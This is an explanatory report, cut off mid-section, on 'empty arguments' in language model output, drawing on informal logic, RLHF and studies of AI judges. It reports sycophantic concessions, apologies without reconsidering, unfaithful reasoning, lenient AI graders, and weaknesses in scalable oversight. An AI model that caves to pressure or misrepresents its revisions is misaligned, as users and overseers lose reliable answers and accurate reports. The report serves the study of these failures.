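# Arguments in form only: how language models produce them and whether human and AI judges notice

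## What an argument needs, and what is missing when only its form is there

In logic, an argument is an attempt to give someone reasons to accept a conclusion. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, constantly produce arguments when they defend recommendations, answer objections and explain how they reached their answers. Some of these texts are *empty arguments*. They have the wording and layout of an argument, such as "because", "therefore" and perhaps a paragraph that opens with "Critics may object", but their stated reasons give no support to the conclusion.

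There is no agreed name for an argument that has only the form of one. Researchers studying argument quality, chatbot training and the use of AI systems as graders have each described parts of the problem in their own terms. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit, speech indifferent to the truth, comes close, but it concerns the speaker's attitude, and a sincere writer can also produce an empty argument.

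### Premise, conclusion and warrant

*Informal Logic*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the study of everyday reasoning, divides an argument into premises, a conclusion and an inference from premises to conclusion. In one of its examples, the forecast is for heavy rain, so you should take an umbrella to work. The forecast is the premise, the advice is the conclusion, and "so" signals the inference. Counting such words will not show whether a text contains an argument, since "because" can also introduce a cause or an explanation, or just add emphasis, and people leave it out when the context makes their reasoning plain.

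The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave the classic account of the step from premise to claim in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, retells Toulmin's main example as a series of challenges. Someone claims that Harry is a British subject. When a challenger asks what supports this, the speaker replies that Harry was born in Bermuda. Toulmin called a premise of this kind the *datum*. The challenger can accept it and still ask how it leads to the claim. The speaker then needs a general rule that permits the step, not another fact about Harry. Here the rule is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Toulmin called this rule the *warrant*.

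The scheme has three more parts. Since the rule holds only "generally", the claim needs a *qualifier*, as in "Harry is *presumably* a British subject". If the challenger doubts the rule, the speaker must produce *backing* for it, in this case the nationality statutes. The third part is the exceptions to the rule, such as that Harry's parents were foreigners or that he has become an American. Toulmin called these exceptions "rebuttals", but below, as in ordinary use, a rebuttal is a reply to an objection.

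The warrant is the part most often left unstated. In *Harnessing Toulmin's theory for zero-shot argument explication*, Gupta, Zuckerman and O'Connor (2024) prompted language models to write out the missing pieces of everyday arguments. They describe the warrant as something the arguer takes for granted as common knowledge, even though the claim no longer follows if the warrant fails. The reader therefore has to supply it, and logicians recommend doing so generously. Under the principle of charity, an interpreter prefers the reading that makes the argument most credible, often by adding the weakest premise that would connect the stated ones to the conclusion.

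That is a sensible policy toward a writer who had some connection in mind. With an empty argument it can backfire, because the reader builds the missing link and then gives the text credit for it. Finding that *some* warrant is available doesn't settle much either. Gupta and colleagues allow a trivial one, "if reason then claim", where the reason is already sufficient. But anyone can write that sentence between any two statements, so what matters is whether the warrant has backing.

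### Acceptable, relevant, sufficient

Toulmin's scheme names the parts of an argument without grading them. For grading, many textbooks use three tests that the Canadian logicians Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair introduced in *Logical Self-Defense* (1977). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation:

- Premises are *acceptable* when they are true, or reasonable to accept in some other way.
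- They are *relevant* when they give the conclusion some support, however little.
- They are *sufficient* when they give enough support to warrant accepting the conclusion.

Hitchcock (2014), in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*, lists the fault that goes with each test: a problematic premise fails acceptability, an irrelevant reason fails relevance, and a hasty conclusion fails sufficiency. The tests have drawn criticism over the decades, and Blair himself, in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, defends them only "in much-modified roles". The rough versions are enough for this report.

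Relevance is the most important test here, and it is easy to pass. A premise is relevant if it makes the conclusion even slightly more credible. Even a false premise can be relevant. A made-up forecast of rain is relevant to taking an umbrella, because it would be a reason to take one if it were true. An empty argument fails this test, unlike a weak argument, whose premises are relevant but not sufficient to support its conclusion.

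The distinction between weak and empty reasons matters because good arguments often consist of reasons that are weak individually. Suppose that in a murder case a witness saw the accused fire, the bullet came from the accused's gun, and the accused had written an email threatening the victim. No single item proves guilt, but together they may be enough. A critic who called each item empty because it was inconclusive would be applying the wrong standard.

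### What a rebuttal, a concession and a justification owe the reader

Johnson later argued that premises plus a conclusion are only the core of an argument. A complete argument also has what he called a *dialectical tier*, in which the arguer deals with objections and rival views. This tier means more work for the writer and more places where an argument can have the form without the content.

A *justification* gives reasons for a claim. The writer must give at least one statement that is distinct from the claim and relevant to it, and must also give a warrant if the reader asks for one.

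A *rebuttal* answers an objection with a claim that, if true, removes or weakens it. Suppose someone objects to the umbrella because strong wind will break it. A writer can reply that the wind will drop before the rain arrives, or that this umbrella has survived stronger wind. The sentence "The wind is a legitimate concern, but it does not undermine the case for an umbrella" has only the form of a rebuttal. It mentions the objection and asserts that it fails, but gives no reason why.

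In a *concession*, the writer grants a point and adjusts the claim to fit, perhaps by making it narrower or less certain. If the claim stays the same, the writer must explain why the granted point doesn't change it. That explanation is missing from one of the short texts that Gupta and colleagues gave to GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Its writer grants that capital punishment is no solution, since courts may make mistakes, then complains about comfortable prisons and concludes that the state "still" needs the death penalty as a deterrent. "Still" implies that the writer has weighed wrongful executions against deterrence, but the text contains no weighing. GPT-4's breakdown reasonably listed the risk of mistakes as the rebuttal and deterrence as the warrant, but the weighing was still missing.

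### Four defects that look alike

Emptiness is easy to confuse with other faults. The umbrella will serve for all four.

- *Empty*: "You should take an umbrella, because having one with you is the sensible choice today." The words after "because" repeat the advice.
- *Irrelevant*: "You should take an umbrella, because the umbrella is a very old invention." This is a separate statement, and a true one, but it has no bearing on today.
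- *Mistaken*: "You should take an umbrella, because the forecast is for heavy rain", when the forecast is for sunshine. The reason would be a good one if it were true.
- *Unfaithful*: the forecast really is for rain and the model cites it, but the model would have given the same advice without any forecast, because the user's question hinted at the answer the user wanted. The reason is good. It just played no part in producing the advice.

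The definition of an empty argument is slightly wider than the example in this list. It also includes a text whose only reason is irrelevant, if no plausible warrant would connect that reason to the claim, because the conclusion still has no support. An argument is not empty merely because it is mistaken or unfaithful.

A reason's relevance can depend on what others have already said. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) imagine a philosopher, Alice, who proposes utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall. Bob objects that the theory struggles when amounts of good are infinite. This is a sensible objection to utilitarianism in general, but it is nearly irrelevant if Alice has explicitly limited her claim to finite cases.

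Their dataset also contains an example of a mistaken reason in flawless form. The dataset consists of *position texts*, which argue for something, and *critiques*, which try to refute them. One position text aims to derive a moral "ought" from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. It concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

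Two critiques open with the same claim, that the argument is logically valid but does not get from "is" to "ought". They differ over which premise is at fault. The first critique targets the premise about what Aunt Dahlia believes, on the ground that it already contains an "ought". This is wrong, since reporting someone's moral belief is not making a moral claim. The second targets the premise that all her beliefs are true, which does have moral content because it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. On a scale from 0 to 1, three expert raters gave the first critique an overall score between 0 and 0.05, and the second between 0.95 and 1. The first critique's error does not show in its wording or layout, and all three raters still gave it full marks for clarity and for attacking a central point.

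A single paragraph in a real text may combine several of these defects by restating its claim, adding an irrelevant fact and ending on a false statistic. But studies often measure only one defect, and their results do not carry over to the others. A fact-checker will catch the false forecast but pass the empty justification, because it contains nothing false. An experiment that deletes part of a model's written reasoning to see whether the answer changes tests faithfulness, but does not measure whether the reasoning was any good.

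### How models learn to write, and how people and other models check them

Much of the way chatbots respond comes from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict such judgements. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

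The reward model gives each answer a single number, *r*. The usual way of tying these numbers to human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It puts the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices that people made. The RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, stresses that each score combines many qualities, including helpfulness and honesty, so a high score does not show whether the annotators liked an answer's reasons or its tidy paragraphs. Lambert also explains that the preferred answer is often only better than the alternative on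 the screen, and both may be wrong. Lambert calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy objective".

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use an *AI judge*, a language model that rates or compares texts. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that the judge is usually given criteria or a rubric, with properties such as correctness, relevance and coherence. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, which instructs the judge to compare two answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, disregard their order and length, explain its assessment briefly, and then name a winner or a tie. Relevance and accuracy are closely related to whether the stated reasons support the conclusion, but the prompt doesn't include that as a criterion. Developers use such verdicts both to evaluate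 models and to create training data, so a judge's blind spots can end up in the models it grades.

An AI judge can give consistent verdicts and still judge badly. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 AI judges and found that judges that gave the same verdict when asked again often had a severe position bias, meaning that the order of the answers swayed the result. But the bias toward longer answers that researchers reported in 2023 had almost vanished in all 21.

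A *chain of thought* is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. In the standard example, given in the RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The model writes that two cans of three make six, that five plus six is eleven, and that the answer is eleven. Developers now train *reasoning models* to write long chains before they respond. Anyone can check the tennis-ball chain line by line, but it may not record how the model got to eleven, even though it looks as if it does. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on how chatbots should argue, cites studies in which models' explanations did not match the process they had followed. *Faithfulness*, which comes in several kinds, is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

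*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let weaker judges supervise systems whose work they could not fully check unaided. A person who cannot evaluate a long technical proposal might still be able to follow a debate between two models about it, or use another model's critique of it. The hope is that checking a specific objection is easier than checking the whole proposal. The overseer then has to judge arguments, and the approach fails if an objection with no substance is as convincing as a real one.

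### Where there is nothing to check but the argument

This problem is not pressing for much AI work, because the output can be checked directly. Someone can run a program that a model writes, and software can verify each step of a mathematical proof. If the code works, an empty justification attached to it is little more than a nuisance.

Other questions have no such check. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) call a question *conceptual* when nobody has a realistically accessible correct answer or an accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Most of philosophy fits this definition, and according to the paper, so does much of the planning for advanced AI. Cooper and colleagues hope that AI systems will help with that planning, but they point out that many of the tasks involved offer no practical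 way to test the result, so people have to rely mostly on argument. A safety plan may come with an excellent-looking case for why it will work when the only way to check it is to read the case closely.

This approach assumes that people can judge arguments more reliably than conclusions. Cooper and colleagues admit that the assumption is hard to justify in theory. Their evidence is mostly historical. Few of the big philosophical debates have ever been settled, yet both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks teach the arguments. That seems right, but it is evidence about trained philosophers reading one another, and AI judges may not share the skill. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a model without special training often gave very high marks to critiques that a human expert considered extremely weak, and it did so more often when a model had written them.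 The dataset's makers had used other AI judges to filter the model-written critiques, which favoured ones that such judges tend to overrate, and this may explain some of the difference between model-written and human-written critiques.

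## Empty rebuttals, concessions and justifications in model outputs

Suppose a town council asks a chatbot whether the public library should open on Sunday afternoons, and the chatbot says it should. It may then have to rebut objections, concede points and justify its answer, and each of these can be empty in a different way. The library examples below are invented. The studies cited with them tested real models, but few set out to count empty arguments, so their figures need some interpretation.

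### Rebuttals

A councillor objects that the library cannot afford the extra staff. The chatbot replies, with the words that signal a rebuttal in italics:

> *While* staffing costs are a common worry, *this view overlooks* the wider value that Sunday opening would bring to the community.

Nothing here is about staff or money. "Overlooks" implies that the councillor has made a mistake, but the sentence doesn't identify one, and the "wider value" is only the recommendation again. A reply with content might be:

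> The library could close on Monday mornings, when it has the fewest visitors, and move those staff hours to Sunday.

If this is true, the objection is much weaker. The reply also uses none of the signal words. A rebuttal can also be empty because it answers an objection that nobody raised ("Some people say that nobody reads any more, but loans rose last year") or states the result of a comparison that was never made ("The benefits clearly outweigh the costs").

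A counterexample rebuts a definition by describing a case that the definition gets wrong. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus defines justice as paying back debts, and Socrates objects that it would be unjust to return a borrowed weapon to an owner who has gone mad and wants it back. If the definition already gets the case right, the reply looks like a refutation but doesn't refute the definition.

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models challenge and repair definitions in long chains. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple starting definitions for 20 concepts, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for *friend*. One copy of a model then described a case that the definition would misclassify, another copy repaired the definition, and the cycle repeated. In one version, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, played both parts for ten rounds. In the other,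 three models from different companies took turns at random for 50 rounds. The chains totaled 7,200 rounds.

Five human raters (the two authors and three philosophy graduate students) judged 60 of the counterexamples that Opus had written. On average they accepted 32% as valid, while Opus, as judge, accepted 60% of the same set. Pairs of human raters agreed with each other on only 57% to 78% of the items, so the 32% is imprecise. But in 96 of the 108 cases where a human and Opus disagreed, the human rejected a counterexample that Opus had accepted.

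Everyone accepted one reply to the definition "A game is an activity done for fun". It described a stressed professional poker player who gets no enjoyment from playing. Poker is still a game, so the definition fails. Everyone rejected a reply to a definition of *neighbour* that required "close proximity". It described a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. This reply is very nearly a pure empty rebuttal, because two miles can be close in the countryside and the case therefore doesn't conflict with the definition at all.

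Other rejected counterexamples were not empty. One challenged a definition of *game* with children's make-believe, which has no fixed rules. Four of the five humans replied that make-believe without rules isn't a game. Opus accepted the case, partly on the authority of developmental psychologists and game theorists. If Opus is right about make-believe, the definition is wrong, so the objection is relevant and at worst mistaken, like the is/ought critique that attacked the wrong premise. Under the study's rating scheme, both the neighbour case and the make-believe case would count as ones the definition already handles. The 68% that the humans rejected therefore includes both empty and mistaken rebuttals.

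The repairs did little to improve the definitions. Over the 50-round chains, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but its accuracy, as rated by Opus, rose a little in the first two rounds and then stopped rising. The share of counterexamples that Opus, the lenient judge, rated valid fell from 48% to 9%, so by the end about nine in ten repairs responded to invalid counterexamples. Although the instructions told models not to fix a definition merely by listing exceptions, the long definitions had become lists of special cases. Drucker and Mahowald also found that showing a model the whole history of its chain made no real difference.

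Part of the decline probably comes from the set-up, which required the models to produce a counterexample in every round. A model that must object but cannot find a flaw will make an empty objection. The result also covers only models from 2025 or earlier. Still, many real uses impose a similar requirement. For example, a model asked for "three weaknesses of this plan" will list three even if it finds fewer.

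In mathematics, by contrast, anyone competent can check whether a proposed counterexample meets the conditions of a conjecture. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) reviewed counterexamples that models had offered to randomly sampled conjectures. Some were real but trivial, such as a graph with a single vertex, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". Some answers included a paragraph headed "Scope" and then listed changes to the conjecture that would exclude the counterexample. A trivial counterexample still has content because it refutes the conjecture as written, but it may not refute the conjecture that the author had in mind.

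### Concessions

Another councillor points out that few buses run on Sundays. The chatbot replies:

> *You're right, and I apologise* for not considering the buses. The library should open on Sunday afternoons.

The italic words signal a concession, but the recommendation is the same as before, and nothing explains why the buses make no difference to it. The chatbot can adjust the claim:

> You're right about the buses. Sunday opening would mainly help people who live nearby, so the council should try it for three months before making it permanent.

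Or it can keep the claim and give a reason:

> You're right about the buses, but most of the library's visitors come on foot, so I would still recommend opening on Sundays.

A concession is also empty when a model changes its claim in response to an objection that gives no reason for the change. For example, the councillor might say only "No, that's wrong", and the chatbot might answer "You're right, the library should stay closed."

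Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, come closest to measuring concessions that don't change the original claim. They asked 14 models questions about health, law, history and four other fields, then challenged each answer with a scripted line such as "That's completely false" or "Your reasoning is flawed". An AI judge labelled the 32,340 replies, recording what happened to the original claim separately from how the model treated the user, because a model can apologise without changing its answer. In one of their examples, a model apologises and then repeats that the capital of the UK is London.

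The models kept their original claim in 65.0% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, abandoned it in 15.1% and replaced it in 1.5%. Yet 85.1% of replies validated the user with an apology, praise or some form of agreement, so at least half of all replies both validated the user and kept the claim. The 32.7% of replies that contained an explicit apology kept the claim only slightly less often than those without one (58.7% compared with 68.1%). Apologies were more common in replies to strong challenges (42.4%) than in replies to mild ones (22.5%).

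Multiplying the two apology figures gives about 19%, so roughly one reply in five apologised and then stood by the same claim. At most that share were empty concessions of this form, because some of those replies will have explained why the claim stands. The AI judge agreed with a human annotator 97% of the time on whether a reply apologised, but only 71% of the time on what had happened to the claim. Two human annotators agreed with each other on the claim 69% of the time.

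The models were usually right to keep their first answers, at least on questions of fact, where about 96% of those answers were correct. The challenges were empty, since "That's completely false" gives no reason to reconsider. The fault in these replies is therefore the apology. Alnasser and colleagues point out that users may take it as a sign that the answer was corrected, and so accept an answer that the model never reconsidered.

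Courteous wording is not in itself a problem. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) tests rewritten comments that soften a moral verdict on a dispute without changing who is in the wrong. The rewrite may hedge, but it may agree with the user only on points the original comment already granted, and the verdict must still be clear. These rules seem a good standard for any concession that doesn't change the conclusion.

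Many replies don't make clear how much they concede. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which examines replies to factual errors, distinguishes explicit pushback ("that is false"), indirect pushback ("needs a minor adjustment") and praise such as "insightful". A reply that calls a false statement insightful and then suggests a minor adjustment is worded as partial agreement, even though there was nothing to agree with.

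When a model concedes a flaw in its work, the concession is empty unless the model changes the work. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, gave models up to five attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to label 842 revisions. The revising model met every request in the feedback in 44% of them, at least partly met one or more in another 34%, and met none in 22%.

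In one of their failures, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 kept revising its answer without making the change it was asked for. It was supposed to advise on side jobs and decline questions on other topics. When a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, it answered, and was told it should have declined. In every later attempt it still argued that painting matters and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions. It failed all five times. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of feedback on the same task, added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

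On coding tasks, Yen and colleagues could automatically check for the crudest kind of empty revision, one identical to the attempt that had just failed. This was true of 48% of revisions by Qwen3 Coder Flash, a model from Alibaba, 6% of those by DeepSeek V3.2, and none by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. These figures don't show how often a model also said it had fixed the problem, which is what would mislead a user.

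Models differ by a similar amount when they respond to feedback from real users. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took complaints from users' conversations and asked two models to improve the answers. Gemini 3 Flash dealt with the complaint in 89% of cases and the much smaller Qwen3-8B in 53%, although these figures come from an AI judge whose ratings agreed only weakly with those of human annotators.

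Models that give in without a reason have received more attention, usually under the name *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) measured how often models gave up a correct answer and fully adopted a wrong one under pressure from the user. OpenAI's GPT-6 models did so in at most 25% of conversations, Mistral's Ministral models in 53% to 81%, DeepSeek's models in 55% to 97%, and Meta's Llama models in 96% to 100%. After a neutral follow-up that proposed no other answer, models changed a correct answer in 0% to 21% of conversations.

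All the models except the GPT-6 pair also corrected themselves at least 79% of the time when the user was right. But a model like Llama gave way to nearly everyone, so its concessions don't show who was right.

Models resist pressure better when they can easily check the user's claim. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), eight models almost never gave up well-established facts over three turns of pressure. On logic puzzles, with their reasoning mode switched off, the models adopted the user's wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when a single clue ruled it out, and in 48.0% when ruling it out took 12 or 16 clues. In the hard puzzles, models often said "you're right" without having checked the answer.

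Conceding to an argument, even a bad one, is different from conceding to social pressure. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, removed the social pressure and showed each model a coherent case for a wrong option after it had answered correctly. Switch rates ranged from 17.5% to 97.3% across seven models. These concessions were mistaken but not necessarily empty, because the models had been given a reason to switch. However, the amount of reasoning made little difference on average, with models switching 48.4% of the time after a one-sentence argument and 50.2% after a ten-sentence one. With enough persistence, any model may give way. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) used sustained argument, and every model tested eventually accepted, or suspended judgement on, claims that it had at first firmly rejected.

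### Justifications

The council now asks the chatbot for its reasons:

> The library should open on Sundays *because* this would be a balanced, forward-looking response to the needs of residents.

"Because" promises a reason, but the rest of the sentence is praise for the recommendation. It mentions needs without naming one. With content it might read:

> The library should open on Sundays because many residents work until after it closes on weekdays, and on Saturdays it is too full for them to find a seat.

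Anyone can dispute these two facts, and the warrant that a library should be open when the people who want to use it are free to come is plain enough to leave unstated. Other empty justifications contain real information that doesn't connect to the claim, such as "because the library has served the town since 1911". An appeal to unnamed research, such as "Studies show that Sunday opening benefits communities", is weak and uncheckable, but not quite empty, because such studies would be a relevant reason if they exist.

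Facts that don't connect are the subject of an unusually clean test from law. Zhang, Gray and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, asked eight models to argue invented trade secret cases from precedent. They described each case as a list of standard facts, which lawyers in this tradition call *factors*, such as "agreed not to disclose" or "security measures". Each set contained a current case and two earlier ones. The argument has three parts:

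- The plaintiff cites an earlier case that a plaintiff won and argues that the current case shares important factors with it.
- The defendant points out how that earlier case differs, and cites the other one as a counterexample.
- The plaintiff replies by showing how the defendant's case differs.

The argument rests on factors that the current case shares with the precedents. In 30 of the sets, it shared none with either precedent. The prompt's instructions for this situation were to write a fixed sentence saying that no common factors exist, and then stop.

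GPT-4o stopped in 26 of the 30 sets. Qwen-QWQ-32B stopped in 17, Llama 4 Maverick in 15, a DeepSeek reasoning model in 7, and Llama 3 70B in one. The other three, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Llama 4 Scout, wrote an argument every time.

The arguments consisted mostly of true statements. In one of its four failures, GPT-4o wrote that "invasive techniques" and "deception" were present in the current case and supported the plaintiff. Both were present, but neither factor appeared in either precedent, so they gave no reason to follow one. On these impossible sets, the models scored between 85% and 99% on Zhang and colleagues' measure of factual accuracy.

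That measure is a little generous. It divides the number of misplaced factors by all the factors in the three cases, roughly 36 in each set, so a score of 85% still allows about five factors in the wrong case. A single misplaced factor is enough to create a false similarity. The DeepSeek model, for example, wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if there were no common factors, and then claimed that two factors were common to both cases when they weren't. The abstention rates count both mistaken arguments like this one and empty ones like GPT-4o's as failures. These rates are from May 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the numbers are more dated than the design of the test. It is one of the few tests in which the right answer is to give no argument.

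The legal exam in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) was more realistic and much smaller. Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes about public contracts, and its candidate members must write a judgment on a described case. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik each wrote one under exam conditions, with access to a database of statutes and past rulings. The official jury graded the three judgments, and then GPT-4o graded them using criteria drawn from the exam's documents and a copy of the correct legal analysis.

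| Judgment by | Jury: legal provisions (of 30) | Jury: language (of 10) | Jury: total (of 100) | GPT-4o: legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o: total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 7 | 37 | 28 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 7 | 30 | 28 | 90 |
| Bielik | 0 | 3 | 8 | 28 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50. All three models' judgments scored zero for their use of legal provisions, which are needed to justify a judgment and correspond to Toulmin's warrants. Bielik repeated provisions that were already in the case description and cited one article without analysing or applying it. GPT-4.1 added excerpts from real rulings that had little to do with the dispute, and addressed a legal problem that the case didn't contain. Claude made a plain error by citing articles that don't exist.

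Karp and colleagues write that the models did exceptionally well on style and language, and that GPT-4.1's text was almost indistinguishable from a professional's. The detailed assessments are less favourable. They include a decent mark of seven out of ten and a poor one of three, and the jury found the legal terminology imprecise and the reasoning difficult to follow. The judgments looked formally correct at first glance, even to the jury, but closer reading revealed the faults.

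GPT-4o evidently did not get past that stage. It gave each judgment 28 out of 30 for legal provisions, and its best and worst totals differed by only five points, while the jury's differed by 29. One case and three texts are weak evidence, but the gap is so large that a bigger sample would be unlikely to close it.

### Why sameness is not emptiness

People who complain that AI writing is hollow often mean that it is all alike. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that it is in *Argument Collapse*. They had models from five companies answer the questions from 195 *New York Times* debates, which invited writers had already answered in short essays. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, the typical essay from each of the five models recommended keeping up basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers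 said something similar. The others wrote about subjects such as advertising, cultural differences and religious purification.

To compare supporting reasons fairly, the researchers picked 16 debates in which several people and all five models had defended the same main argument. An AI system split the essays into sub-arguments, meaning the separate claims, pieces of evidence and qualifications that back up the main one. A sub-argument counted as unique if no other essay in its group made substantially the same point. Since larger groups offer more chances of a match, the comparison used samples of equal size. If a group has *n* sub-arguments and one of them has *d* matches, the probability that it has no match in a random sample of *m* that includes it is

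C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In a group of ten, for instance, a sub-argument with two matches would be unique in about 42% of samples of four. Averaging over the whole group gives its unique rate.

The rate was 9.1% for the models and 41.0% for people. In longer essays from the *Boston Review*, which the researchers matched less strictly, it was 16.3% for the models and 42.2% for people. When the researchers asked the models to make their essays as varied as possible, the models' rate for the newspaper debates rose to 22.9%.

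The size of the gap depends on how the comparison was made. Each model was represented by its most typical essay on the question, which probably increases overlap. The definition of a match is also loose. If only equivalent sub-arguments count as matches, the rates become 60.6% for models and 94.9% for people. But the models repeat one another more than people do under either definition.

The models' reasons also tended to be more general and more hedged. On computer security, a human writer said that companies neglect cheap measures, naming complex passwords and frequent software patches. A model wrote about the "significant externalities" of security failures, meaning costs that fall on people outside the company. Kim and colleagues describe such reasons as hard to falsify. The models also did less to build a case before making a proposal. After a paragraph of support, they went straight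 to a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for people.

Similarity doesn't make these arguments empty, because emptiness depends on how a reason relates to its conclusion. If five models all recommend washing your hands because it prevents disease, the fifth has as good a reason as the first. A writer who defended hand-washing because soap is an old invention would score as unique, even though that reason doesn't support the conclusion. Kim and colleagues say that they measured diversity, not quality.

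Generality is a better warning sign, but it is still unreliable. One of their examples of an abstract sub-argument, written by an OpenAI model, is that crime laboratories should be independent of the police and prosecutors because this would shield analysts from pressure and bias. This is a good reason even though it names no laboratory or case.

One of their smaller analyses bears more directly on emptiness. In 26 debates with two clear sides, they measured how often essays on opposite sides relied on substantially the same sub-argument. The rate was 12.7% for models and 6.5% for people. A reason that fits both sides equally well doesn't support either of them. For example, "a balanced, forward-looking response to the needs of residents" would also fit a decision to keep the library closed. But opponents can share a definition or a background fact and draw different conclusions from it,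 and the models' overlap included many definitions. When the researchers counted only equivalent sub-arguments, both rates fell below 1%.

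## How to measure whether a text supports what it claims

A reason that would suit both sides of a debate is a sign of an empty argument, but spotting one takes judgement. Researchers make the check more systematic in four main ways: they rebuild the argument and look for missing steps, ask the questions that an argument of its type should answer, edit the text to see whether readers' ratings change, or count features of its wording and meaning. Other measures address related problems. For instance, the Bullshit Index compares a model's statements with its apparent beliefs, and step-level causal scores test whether a line of written reasoning affects the model's answer.

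### Rebuilding the argument

*Argument reconstruction* means listing a text's conclusion and its premises, including those the writer left unstated, and then judging whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

Betz and Richardson (2021), in *DeepA2*, use a short text which says that destroying human embryos is unethical because intentionally killing innocent human beings is wrong. In slightly simpler words, their reconstruction is:

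1. Killing innocent human beings is wrong.
2. Human embryos are innocent human beings.
3. Therefore, killing human embryos is wrong.

The text doesn't state the second premise, which is the one an opponent is most likely to dispute. But Betz and Richardson give another reconstruction, which they consider equally legitimate. It replaces that premise with a conditional: if killing innocent human beings is wrong, so is killing a human embryo. The conclusion still follows, but the disputed claim about what an embryo is no longer appears. How visible a gap is therefore depends partly on who reconstructs the argument.

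Some of the checks are mechanical. Betz and Richardson's software tests whether any premise is identical to the conclusion, whether the argument uses every premise, and whether the conclusion follows logically. The first test catches a justification that repeats the claim exactly but misses one that rewords it. It would flag "You should take an umbrella, because you should take an umbrella" but not "You should take an umbrella, because having one with you is the sensible choice today."

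In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process. A language model writes a reconstruction of the argument and translates it into formal logic. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, tests whether the conclusion follows and removes premises that no proof needs. An AI judge then checks whether the result represents the original accurately and includes every necessary premise and no unnecessary ones. If a check fails, the model tries again.

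Across 3,175 arguments, the system's average reconstruction had about eight premises, 41% of them implicit. A missing premise is therefore normal, and finding one does not show that an argument is empty.

All of the system's reconstructions passed the solver's test in the evaluation, but so did those of an older system that often distorted the text. When an AI judge compared how accurately the two systems' reconstructions represented the original, it preferred the older system's in only 21% of the comparisons that had a winner. Logical validity is easy to achieve because, as Ryu and colleagues explain, anyone can add the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." *ReviewScore* (2025), which reconstructs arguments from peer reviews, reports that its reconstructions often contain trivial conditional premises.

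The method's main error is that it can repair the argument it is supposed to test. If the software adds the premise "if the umbrella is a very old invention, you should take one today", the solver will accept the argument. Like any trivial warrant, the added premise still needs backing.

The risk is greater when the software is given the desired result. In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) tell a model whether a premise supports or contradicts a claim, then ask for the missing steps. That is reasonable for texts whose structure experts have already mapped, but not for a test for emptiness, which has to establish whether the support exists. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) adds a useful control by generating both helpful premises and unhelpful ones that don't lead to the claim,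 so researchers can see whether the method tells them apart.

### When the score measures the answer format

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) show in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* that a reconstruction test can easily mislead. They took arguments from encyclopedia articles on three moral theories. They gave models a passage with an argument's premises and asked for the conclusion, or gave them the conclusion and asked for the premises. An AI judge then matched the models' answers to a reference list.

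The score was F1, which combines precision (*P*, the share of the model's answers that are correct) with recall (*R*, the share of the reference answers that the model found):

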